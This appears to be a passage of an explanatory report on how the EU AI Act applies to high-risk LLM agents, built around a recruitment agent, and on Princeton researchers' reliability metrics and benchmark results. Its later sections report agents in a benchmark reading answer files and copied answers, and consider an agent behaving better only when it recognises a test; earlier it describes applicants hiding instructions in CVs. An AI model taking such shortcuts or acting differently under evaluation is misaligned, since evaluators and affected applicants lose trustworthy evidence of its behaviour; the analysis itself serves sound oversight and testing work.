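The recruiter's look at the shortlist does not change the classification either. One of the Commission's examples is a ranking tool that is high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision, even though users may review and override every recommendation. A provider cannot lower the classification by adding an approval button, although human involvement can help to show that a task is merely preparatory.

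The whole agent is therefore high-risk, including the parts that only send email. An applicant's own AI tool for tailoring a CV to a vacancy is not high-risk, because the applicant uses it outside the employer's control. The recruitment agent will probably read many CVs that other AI systems have optimised, and its provider should test how it handles them.

### What "consistently" means in Article 15

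The Act does not explicitly require high-risk systems to be predictable. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes robustness tests "for safety and predictability". This is a sensible way to apply Article 15 of the Act, but the institute added the word "predictability".

The nearest wording is in Article 15(1), which requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (European Commission, *Article 15*). According to the appliedAI Institute's engineering guide to the Act, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, the Act does not clearly define these three terms.

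Read literally, Article 15(1) requires steady levels of performance over time, which is weaker than requiring the same result whenever someone repeats a task. The recruitment agent could handle 95 per cent of CVs correctly in both January and June, yet change three of the ten names on its shortlist each time the employer runs it again. Its accuracy would be consistent, but an individual applicant's chance of being shortlisted would still depend partly on luck.

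Other provisions support a stricter reading. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and "inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, and a shortlist that changes between identical runs is arguably an inconsistency. Article 9 requires tests to ensure that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose. A recruitment agent is meant to identify suitable candidates, and one that selects different people each time does this unreliably unless they are equally suitable. An authority could reasonably rely on either provision, but no court has yet ruled on them.

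The Act therefore covers much of what predictability means, though it does not use the word. It requires providers to test behaviour, tell deployers what to expect and keep performance steady. How much predictability this produces depends largely on the numerical requirements for each duty, which the legislators did not set.

### Testing against thresholds: Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are in normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. After release, it must repeat the process with what it learns from monitoring. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but Article 9 does not specify what level is acceptable or who decides. In practice the provider decides, and an authority may later disagree.

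The provider must test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A metric is a quantity to measure, such as the share of qualified applicants the agent wrongly rejects. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", but the term most naturally means a limit on how often something may happen. Such limits suit LLM agents, because no provider could truthfully promise that an agent will never make a particular mistake.

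Suppose the software company sets a limit of 2 per cent for wrongful rejections and tests the agent on 1,000 qualified applicants. If the agent wrongly rejects 16 of them, the measured rate is 1.6 per cent, but the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 2.4 per cent, so the agent may really be over the limit. If the company tests 10,000 applicants and finds 160 wrongful rejections, the measured rate is the same, but the upper bound falls to about 1.8 per cent, which supports the company's claim that the agent meets the limit.

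The company chose the metric, the limit, the sample size and the level of confidence. The words "prior defined" mean that it should not move the limit after a bad result, but they do not prevent it from choosing an easy limit at the start. The company has to record its tests in its technical documentation, which an authority can ask to see. A 2026 amendment simplified documentation duties for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

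A single error rate also does not show whether the 16 errors are random or affect the same people every time, perhaps because they all have foreign degrees. The company can find out by running each CV through the agent several times, but Article 9 does not specify how many.

It makes sense for legislators to leave these choices to providers, because the Act covers both CV ranking and robot-assisted surgery, and a tolerable error rate for the first would be far too high for the second. However, this means the company with the most to gain from a lenient threshold sets it. For recruitment agents, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, the pre-release check that a system meets the requirements, so no outside body has to approve the threshold.

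### Telling the deployer what to expect: Article 13

Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that describe the system's capabilities and limitations. The instructions must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity the deployer can expect, including the accuracy metrics, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. They must also describe foreseeable situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

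This is the closest the Act comes to a duty of predictability, because the deployer needs this information to form reliable expectations. *Recital 74*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains Article 15 and urges providers to communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements.

An employer using the recruitment agent would learn very little from a claim of 95 per cent accuracy alone. Useful instructions might state that the company tested the agent on English and Polish CVs for office jobs, with up to 500 applicants per vacancy. They might also state that the agent wrongly rejects 1.6 per cent of qualified applicants, but 5 per cent when CVs are scans, and that seven of the ten shortlisted names are usually the same when the employer repeats a run. Knowing this, the employer could send scanned CVs to a person and run the agent more than once for important posts.

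The provider both chooses the accuracy metric and measures the result, so it can pick a metric that makes the product look good. Suppose 400 people apply for a post and ten are suitable. An agent that rejects everyone is right about 390 of them, which makes it 97.5 per cent accurate. A provider that published only this figure would be giving a true number but leaving out what the employer most needs to know, which is that the agent missed every suitable candidate. An authority could object that the metric does not suit the purpose, but the employer would have to notice the problem first.

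Disclosure also works worst for the least predictable agents. If no one has found a pattern in an agent's failures, the provider has no particular circumstances to describe in the instructions. An honest provider would disclose that the failures have no known pattern and give the overall failure rate.

The employer receives these instructions, but Article 13 gives applicants no right to see them, so a rejected applicant could not use it to learn that the agent makes more mistakes with scanned CVs like hers.

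### An "appropriate level" of performance: Article 15

The provider also initially decides what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity is appropriate. According to Recital 74, the level depends on the system's intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". This standard rises as technology improves, so an error rate acceptable in 2027 may be too high in 2029 if competing agents make far fewer errors by then.

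Like the OECD's wording, the reference to the state of the art lets the provider of an inconsistent agent argue that no company can yet do better. But the recital also mentions intended purpose, so an authority could reply that even the best available agent is not good enough to decide who gets an interview. That would be the better reading where people's livelihoods are at stake, because otherwise providers could justify an inadequate agent by showing that the rest of the industry does no better.

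Article 15(2), as published in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with metrology (measurement science) and benchmarking authorities. This does not oblige providers to reach a particular score on any benchmark. Harmonised standards may supply more precise methods, but according to the European Parliament's timeline, the European standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

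Robustness under Article 15 includes coping with faults in the system's environment. Suppose the applicant database stops responding after the recruitment agent has opened 250 of 400 CVs. A robust agent would report the failure and wait, rather than rank those 250 and reject everyone else. The Act suggests technical redundancy, such as backup plans and fail-safe mechanisms, but lets the provider choose the solution.

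The cybersecurity requirement covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is making such an attempt, because she is allowed to send a CV but not to control the ranking. The provider must make the agent resilient to this, but Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for attacks. A provider could set one in its own tests, for example by requiring that fewer than 1 in 1,000 hidden instructions change a ranking. That figure would hold only for the attacks tested, and applicants can invent new ones.

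### Planned changes, continued learning and drift

The tests before release apply to one version of an agent, but agents change. The Act therefore requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

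Planned adaptation does not count as a substantial modification. Suppose the recruitment agent lets each employer adjust, within fixed limits, how much experience counts relative to qualifications. The software company tests the agent across that range and documents the results. When an employer moves the setting, the rankings change, but the company has already assessed that effect.

Replacing the underlying language model is a harder case. The company could state in its original assessment that it will switch models twice a year and release each new version only if it passes the original tests. But it would know only that a change was coming, not how the new model would behave. It is debatable whether such a change counts as "foreseen". A careful provider would carry out a new assessment, since a model that passes the old tests could still fail in new ways.

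Under Article 43(4) of the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. If an agent learns from which candidates recruiters invite to interview, for example, its provider would have to specify what it may learn and how much its performance may change, such as that wrongful rejections may never exceed the 2 per cent limit. A general statement that the agent improves with use would hardly meet this condition, because it would allow any change.

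Article 15 adds a duty to control feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The recruitment agent could easily create one, because recruiters mostly invite people from its shortlist. The agent would keep receiving evidence in favour of its past choices and learn almost nothing about the good candidates it had rejected.

Behavioural drift differs from both cases because nobody specified the change in advance. Suppose the recruitment agent saves notes after each task. It records that a manager in Lyon turned down two career changers, then repeats the point more strongly in later notes. After six months the agent rejects most career changers, although the language model is the same and no engineer has changed the system.

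Article 3(23) does not require a substantial modification to be made by a person. Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act's definition of an AI system, which mentions adaptiveness after deployment, already covers an agent's accumulation of memory. If the agent's notes push wrongful rejections above the company's limit, they arguably amount to a substantial modification. But each note has only a small effect, so the company may not be able to identify the day the agent stopped complying.

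Performance can also decline while the agent stays the same. If most applicants start writing their CVs with AI, the CVs may lose the differences in wording that the agent relied on to tell applicants apart. Since the system has not changed, there is no substantial modification, but the provider still has to respond because Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's life.

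### Whether an agent with untraceable drift can comply

Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act. If they are right, then from December 2027 a provider could not lawfully put an agent with long-term memory on the market for recruitment unless the provider could trace how the agent's behaviour changes.

The text of the Act strongly supports this conclusion. The provider must keep performance consistent, and it cannot know whether the agent needs a new conformity assessment unless it can detect a substantial modification. The logging rules also require records that help identify situations that may lead to such a modification. An agent whose drift leaves no usable record would breach those rules even if its rankings stayed good.

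The conclusion is less sweeping if the provider can detect drift but not explain it, for example if it sees that rankings have shifted but cannot find the notes that caused the shift. Articles 9 and 15 require the provider to control risk and performance, but not to explain the cause of every change. The provider could run the same 2,000 CVs of qualified applicants through the agent every week and restore an earlier copy of the agent's memory whenever the results deteriorate.

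Such a test easily catches large changes but can miss small ones. If the agent wrongly rejects 1.5 per cent of these applicants at release, the company should expect about 30 errors a week. A sudden doubling to 60 would be obvious, but a rise to 1.8 per cent means about 36 errors, which is within ordinary random variation. An increase of 0.05 percentage points a week would be too small to detect from one week to the next, yet it would add 2.6 points in a year. The company therefore has to compare each week's result with the agent's performance at release as well as with the previous week's result.

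Weekly tests are harder when every customer's agent has its own memory. A company with 200 employers as customers would have 200 agents whose behaviour changes in different ways, and testing the original version would not show how the agent in Lyon now behaves. The company would have to test each copy, limit what the agents can store or clear their memories regularly. An agent that forgets is less useful to an employer that wants it to learn local preferences, but the trouble with career changers also began with those preferences.

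Nannini and colleagues are therefore right about agents whose changes nobody can detect or reconstruct, but their conclusion does not exclude every agent with a memory. A provider that keeps dated copies of the memory, limits what it may change and tests each copy turns much of the drift into planned adaptation. The number of agents that remain untraceable will depend on how much providers are willing to spend on these controls.

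### Whether technology-neutral law is enough

Nannini and colleagues think legislators deliberately gave agents no special category in the AI Act because they wanted a definition of AI systems that would not need an update for every new design. The European Commission takes the same approach in its draft guidelines, where agents are one example of linked systems under a general rule.

That rule handles the recruitment agent well. The agent's purpose is clear and falls under the uses listed in Annex III, and the company cannot avoid the rule by splitting the agent into parts. A separate law for agents would add little here, and companies would argue about whether their products were agents.

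Critics doubt that general rules will be enough in practice. Nannini and colleagues quote a 2025 report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which predicted that the planned standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They add that the technology policy committee of ACM Europe, an association of computing professionals, raised similar concerns about oversight in October 2025. They also summarise academic criticism similar to that of Gardhouse and colleagues, who argue that agents strain the Act's assumptions. Nannini and colleagues reply that the academic critics have largely ignored the standards and product-safety procedures through which providers would comply.

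The reply is fair, but those standards are mostly unfinished. Security researchers have catalogued attacks on agents, but Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that this work came too late for the working drafts of the cybersecurity standard. They also report that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, their use of tools or changes in their behaviour while running. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk called its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The May 2026 draft has since clarified classification, but the Commission has left explaining how to meet Articles 9, 13 and 15 to later guidelines.

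A general office assistant illustrates the critics' point better than the recruitment agent does. It might chase invoices and also help a manager decide whom to promote, which is an Annex III use. The user chooses the purpose each time, but the provider has to classify the assistant once, before selling it. The Commission's reading of intended purpose makes the provider responsible for uses the provider failed to exclude, but it does not specify which thresholds to test when the tasks could be almost anything.

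Better guidance could solve part of this problem without new legislation, for example by explaining how to choose test tasks for an agent with many uses. But guidance could not extend the high-risk duties to harmful agents outside the areas listed in Annex III. The Commission must review that list every year and can add uses only within the eight existing areas. Coding agents usually fall outside these areas, so legislators would normally have to amend the Act to apply Articles 9 to 15 to them.

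## How an agent's predictability is measured

The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk agents against "probabilistic thresholds" but lets them choose what to measure. Most developers would start with accuracy, the share of test tasks an agent completes correctly. In a comment to NIST, a Princeton University research group, Rabanser and colleagues, complained that today's benchmarks measure almost only this kind of capability. The group has proposed twelve further metrics in four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

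The group drew these dimensions from aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other industries where failures can kill people. Engineers there define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think nobody can yet calculate this for LLM agents in general, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure and an agent may face almost any task. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. The provider of a recruitment agent can come closer to meeting these requirements than the maker of a general office assistant. The provider can define a failure as the wrongful rejection of a qualified applicant, and state which languages and kinds of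 job its tests covered and how many applicants they included.

Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether the actions come in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and similar quantities stay steady |
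| Robustness | Fault | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much accuracy survives changes in data formats and tool names |
| | Prompt | How much accuracy survives a rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How close each confidence rating is to the actual result |
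| Safety | Compliance | The share of runs in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The dimension called "predictability" is narrower than the ISO term and concerns only the agent's confidence in its own work.

### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times and records *p*, the share of runs that succeed. The score for the task is

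(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed.

If the software company runs one qualified applicant's CV through its recruitment agent ten times and the agent correctly shortlists her in eight of them, the score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A score this low is reasonable for an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time, because the chance of five right runs in a row is only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The chance of at least one right run in five is above 99.9 per cent. Some benchmarks report this higher figure, which suits a programmer who can generate five solutions and keep the one that works, but an applicant normally gets only one run.

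The formula treats success and failure alike. An agent that shortlists her in only two of ten runs also scores 0.36, and one that rejects her every time scores 1. On Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, for instance, a small model from 2024 has an outcome consistency of 0.76 despite an accuracy of only 20.5 per cent. The metric also ignores differences between failures, so two wrong shortlists with no names in common count as the same outcome. A provider of recruitment software should therefore also measure how many names the shortlists share.

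Scores from a few runs tend to be too high. An agent whose every result is a coin toss should score 0, but it would average 0.2 over five runs per task and 0.33 over three, because short series of tosses often come out lopsided. For a task with success probability *p* and *K* runs, the expected excess is 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. The group knowingly accepted this when it chose to describe the observed runs instead of estimating long-run behaviour. Scores from three runs are therefore not comparable with scores from ten.

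The group has already corrected this metric after four readers noticed a mistake. According to its online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula in the preprint gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, whether the agent succeeded in four runs out of five or in two.

Two further metrics compare the agent's steps, one by the mix of actions and the other by their order. Suppose that in one run the recruitment agent opens a CV, checks a professional licence, ranks the candidate and sends an email, and in another it ranks the candidate before checking the licence. Both runs contain the same actions, so the first metric gives 1. For the second, the tester counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Here two edits over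 four steps give a score of 0.5. An auditor would care about the change in order because in the second run the licence check could not have affected the ranking.

Resource consistency falls as cost, time or the number of calls varies more between runs. The tester divides the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean, averages these ratios and raises e to the power of minus that average. If handling a vacancy costs €2 on average, with a standard deviation of €1, the score for cost alone is e^−0.5, or about 0.61.

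### Robustness

Prompt robustness compares accuracy on reworded requests with accuracy on the original ones:

prompt robustness = accuracy with reworded requests ÷ accuracy with original requests

The group caps the result at 1, so an agent doesn't score higher if the new wording improves its performance. If the recruitment agent handles 90 per cent of CVs correctly when the employer asks for "at least three years of payroll experience", but 81 per cent when the employer asks for "3+ yrs payroll", its score is 0.9.

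The same ratio measures fault robustness and environment robustness. To test fault robustness, the tester makes some tool calls fail, for example with a timeout. To test environment robustness, the tester changes the form of the data but keeps its meaning. In an applicant database, the tester might change "14:00" to "2 PM" or rename the field that holds the interview time.

The ratio compares averages, so it can hide changes in individual cases. An agent that wrongly rejects 20 applicants under one wording and a different 20 under another scores a perfect 1. Claude 3 Haiku also scored 1 for prompt robustness on τ-bench, since rewording did not lower its already poor accuracy.

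Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial attacks, so an employer can't rely on a high robustness score as evidence that an agent will resist instructions hidden in CVs. Testing with random typos and timeouts is a poor substitute for testing against an attacker, who can try a hundred phrasings and keep the one that works. The software company needs separate attack tests and should report the success rate of the best attack it found, since the average attack matters much less.

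### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. An employer could obtain the same self-rating, but most customers of commercial models can't use more sophisticated methods, such as inspecting the probabilities inside the model.

To measure calibration, the tester sorts the results into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

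calibration = 1 − Σ (share of results in the group × |success rate − average confidence|)

Suppose the recruitment agent states 90 per cent confidence on 100 CVs and is correct on 70, then states 60 per cent confidence on another 100 and is correct on 60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. Each group holds half the results, so the average gap is 0.1 and the calibration score is 1 minus 0.1, or 0.9.

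A well-calibrated agent can still give no warning of its mistakes. If it states 95 per cent confidence on every CV and is right on 95 per cent of them, its calibration is perfect, but the employer cannot use its confidence to decide which CVs to check. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The tester forms every possible pair of one success and one failure, and calculates the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 1 means that the agent was more confident about every success than about any failure, while random ratings score about 0.5.

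The Brier score combines both properties. With *c* as the stated confidence and *y* as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

An agent that is 90 per cent confident about a CV has a squared error of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Its expected score is best when it states its true chance of success, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

The group summarises the predictability dimension with the Brier score alone, which is questionable because the score also rises with accuracy. An agent that is right half the time and always states 50 per cent confidence scores 0.75, while one that is right 95 per cent of the time and always states 95 per cent scores about 0.95. Neither agent can identify any of its failures in advance. Discrimination is a better measure of whether an agent can flag its own mistakes.

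### Safety

Compliance is the share of runs in which the agent breaks none of a list of rules, such as verifying a customer's identity. Harm severity covers only the runs with a violation. The tester gives each of them a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for its worst violation and subtracts the average weight from 1. The combined score is

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its expected seriousness. On Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, OpenAI's model from April 2026 has a compliance of 0.936 and a harm severity of 0.4. It therefore broke a rule in 6.4 per cent of runs with an average weight of 0.6, and its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96.

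Multiplying the frequency of breaches by their severity can give quite different agents the same score. A recruitment agent that commits a minor breach in 4 per cent of runs scores 0.99, as does one that commits a grave breach, such as deleting the applicant database, in 1 per cent of runs. Because an average can also hide rare disasters, the group left safety out of its overall reliability score, which is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability.

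The researchers used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to decide which runs contained violations, giving it the record of each run and the list of rules. They acknowledge that such a judge has reliability problems. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2 per cent of clean runs, an agent that never breaks a rule gets a compliance score of 0.98. An error of that size could reverse the order of the best models. A provider that uses an AI judge should have people check a random sample of its verdicts, including runs it passed. This weakness does not affect accuracy or consistency, because the benchmarks compare results with a fixed answer.

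### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or calculating, and an answer must match the key exactly. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state.

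Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the group used the remaining 26. Faulty answer keys distort calibration as well as accuracy, because an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident looks overconfident if the key is wrong. On Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a calibration of 0.56 on the original tasks and 0.77 on the clean ones.

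The protocol called for five runs of each task. The researchers turned off random word selection where a model allowed it. Results still varied because small rounding differences arise when servers process many requests at once. A provider therefore cannot make an agent fully consistent by changing that setting alone.

The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task five times, with the typos and abbreviations of hurried users. To test fault robustness, they set 20 per cent of tool calls to fail. In their pseudocode, however, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of recovery. Only about 2 per cent of calls would therefore end in an error that the agent had to handle, which may help to explain why most models scored close to 1.

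### What improved and what did not

The table gives the group's scores for five models, with τ-bench restricted to the clean tasks.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Calibration | Discrimination | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
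| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

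Calibration and compliance improved most clearly. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64 per cent of its τ-bench runs, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for the newest models in the table. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models recovered well from technical faults, but some still did noticeably worse when a user rephrased a request.

Consistency improved much less. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists GPT-5.5's outcome consistency as only 0.60, and the Princeton group found that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. Google's models are a partial exception, rising from 0.73 to 0.84. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can attempt a task in more ways.

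Small differences in τ-bench scores mean little. GPT-5.5 scored 0.829 for outcome consistency, up from the 0.795 listed for GPT-5.2 on Princeton University's page *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. These scores, and the accuracies listed beside them, fit three runs per task better than the five in the protocol. If there were three, GPT-5.2 passed some runs and failed others on six of the 26 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on five, so a difference of one task accounts for the entire gain.

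On GAIA, discrimination stagnated or fell. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points while discrimination dropped from 0.77 to 0.57. The Brier score still rose from 0.64 to 0.80, so the newer model is more predictable by the group's summary measure, although its confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones far less well. On τ-bench, discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.72 with OpenAI's newer model, but both Gemini Flash models did little better than chance. If an employer sent the CVs with the lowest confidence to a recruiter, a discrimination score of 0.52 would mean the selection was hardly better than random.

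The group concedes that two benchmarks are a narrow basis for general claims, and it tested each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Neither benchmark involves hiring, and the tracker has no scores for the much stronger models released since May 2026. The software company should therefore use the group's method but produce its own figures by testing its own agent on realistic CVs.

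### How many runs a provider needs

Five runs per task can show that an agent is grossly inconsistent, but a provider needs far more runs to support a claim about rare errors. If the software company wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its agent handles at least 99 per cent of qualified applicants correctly, it should ask how likely a slightly worse agent would be to pass the same test by luck.

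An agent with a true success rate of 99 per cent has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of completing *n* independent runs without a failure. The company needs this probability to fall below 5 per cent, which first happens at 299 runs, so 299 runs without a failure are enough.

If the company wants to allow one failure, it must add the probability of exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number of runs that satisfies this is 473. To show 99.9 per cent success without a failure, the company would need 2,995.

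The company has to choose its rule before it starts testing. Suppose it plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 99 per cent then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 to about 7.6 per cent. A company that kept extending the test after every failure could pass a poor agent quite often.

The company also has to decide what counts as a run. If a failure means one wrongful rejection, each CV can be a run. If it means any error in the shortlist for a vacancy, the company needs 299 vacancies, each with its own CVs, which makes the test much more expensive.

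Referrals to a human need a rule too. Pan and colleagues would count asking for human review as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion. That seems right for a recruitment agent that cannot read a scanned CV. But an agent could then pass the test by referring every difficult case, so the company should also limit the share of cases the agent may refer.

### Correlated runs and changing conditions

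The calculation assumes that runs are independent and resemble real use. Running one CV 299 times would show how the agent treats that CV but almost nothing about how it treats other applicants. Running 30 CVs ten times each would give the company 300 results, but they would not be independent, because runs of the same CV tend to succeed or fail together.

Statisticians often approximate the effect by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per CV and *r* is the correlation between them. With ten runs per CV and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. If none failed, they would support a claim of only about 95 per cent success. Repeated runs are the right way to measure consistency, but the company needs many different CVs to estimate the error rate among applicants. Even these may be correlated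 if they all come from one vacancy or share a template.

The same problem affects systems made of several agents. Suppose the company adds a second agent to check the first, and each misses 5 per cent of errors. If they missed errors independently, only 0.25 per cent would get past both. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying the rates underestimates how many errors get through. In the worst case, the checker misses the same errors as the first agent, and the full 5 per cent get past both.

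Pan and colleagues hold that test evidence stays valid only while the conditions of the test remain materially unchanged, and that a new model, prompt or tool calls for fresh tests of whatever it affects. If the company ran its 299 tests in October and changed the agent's instructions in November, the results would be good evidence only about the earlier version. Applicants can change too, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals even if the agent stays the same.

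### What tests of behaviour can miss

A test supports a prediction about real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. The Princeton group audited its own GAIA setup and found how easily this assumption could fail. Agents could see the benchmark's name in folder names and could access a file containing the correct answers. In many cases, they went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The group removed the name and the answers and blocked common sites that hosted copies before producing its final results.

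The audit shows that agents can have the clues to recognise a test, but not that any agent behaved more carefully because it recognised one. If a recruitment agent ignored applicants' foreign-sounding names only when it detected a test, 299 flawless test runs would measure its test behaviour precisely but give no information about its treatment of real applicants, and more runs would not help. The company could mix test CVs with real ones and have recruiters re-examine a random sample of live decisions. That makes a test harder to recognise, although no one can prove that an agent has found no remaining clue.

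Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent may be consistent, robust and well calibrated "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent". Suppose the software company marks a test CV as suitable if earlier recruiters hired the person, and those recruiters avoided career changers. An agent that learned to reject career changers would match this answer key every time, so its accuracy, consistency and calibration could all be perfect. Someone would have to check the answer key itself to discover the problem, for example by asking independent recruiters to judge the same CVs.

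An agent can also reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning, which Pan and colleagues count as a failure. If the agent shortlists a qualified applicant because it mistook her graduation year for her years of experience, an outcome test records a success, but the same error could lead it to misjudge the next applicant. Testers can look for such errors in the agent's written reasoning, but that text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

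### Whether better models will make these measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth measuring separately from capability, although some people expect sufficiently capable models to be reliable too. An agent that is always right is also consistent, and it can truthfully state 100 per cent confidence every time. They reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models have not reached, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

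For outcome consistency, the objection is stronger than this reply suggests. An agent with average accuracy *a* scores at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80 per cent accuracy, 0.81 at 95 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent. Measuring outcome consistency therefore adds less information as agents approach perfect accuracy on a set of tasks.

The other dimensions do not follow from accuracy in this way. A model can do very well on a benchmark's original wording but worse on a paraphrase. A high success rate also does not show whether the rare failure is a misspelt name or a deleted database. The Gemini results on GAIA show that discrimination can even fall while accuracy rises.

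Unpredictable failures matter more when nobody checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it acts alone. Greater accuracy reduces the number of failures but does not make the remaining ones easier to find. A recruitment agent that assesses 99 per cent of 400 applicants correctly still makes four mistakes. If its confidence does not help to identify them, a recruiter would on average have to reread about 320 CVs to reach the fourth mistake, and would not know that it was the last.

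## Records, human oversight and incident reports

Tests before release cannot catch every error, so the AI Act also regulates what happens while a high-risk agent is in use. The agent must record what it does, and a person must be able to understand the agent and intervene. If something goes seriously wrong, the companies involved must tell an authority, and the provider must correct the system. The other steps depend on the records, because nobody can investigate an error such as a wrongful rejection without them.

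### Logging and how long to keep the logs

*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and supervise its daily operation. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems, such as recruitment agents, must decide for themselves which events to record, although a European logging standard is in preparation.

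Under Article 26, the employer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 19 sets the same minimum for the provider. If the agent runs on the software company's servers, the employer may control little more than its own applicant database and mailbox. The developer of the language model holds further records, but Article 12 applies to high-risk systems, not to the models inside them. The software company therefore needs a contract that gives it access to whatever the developer records.

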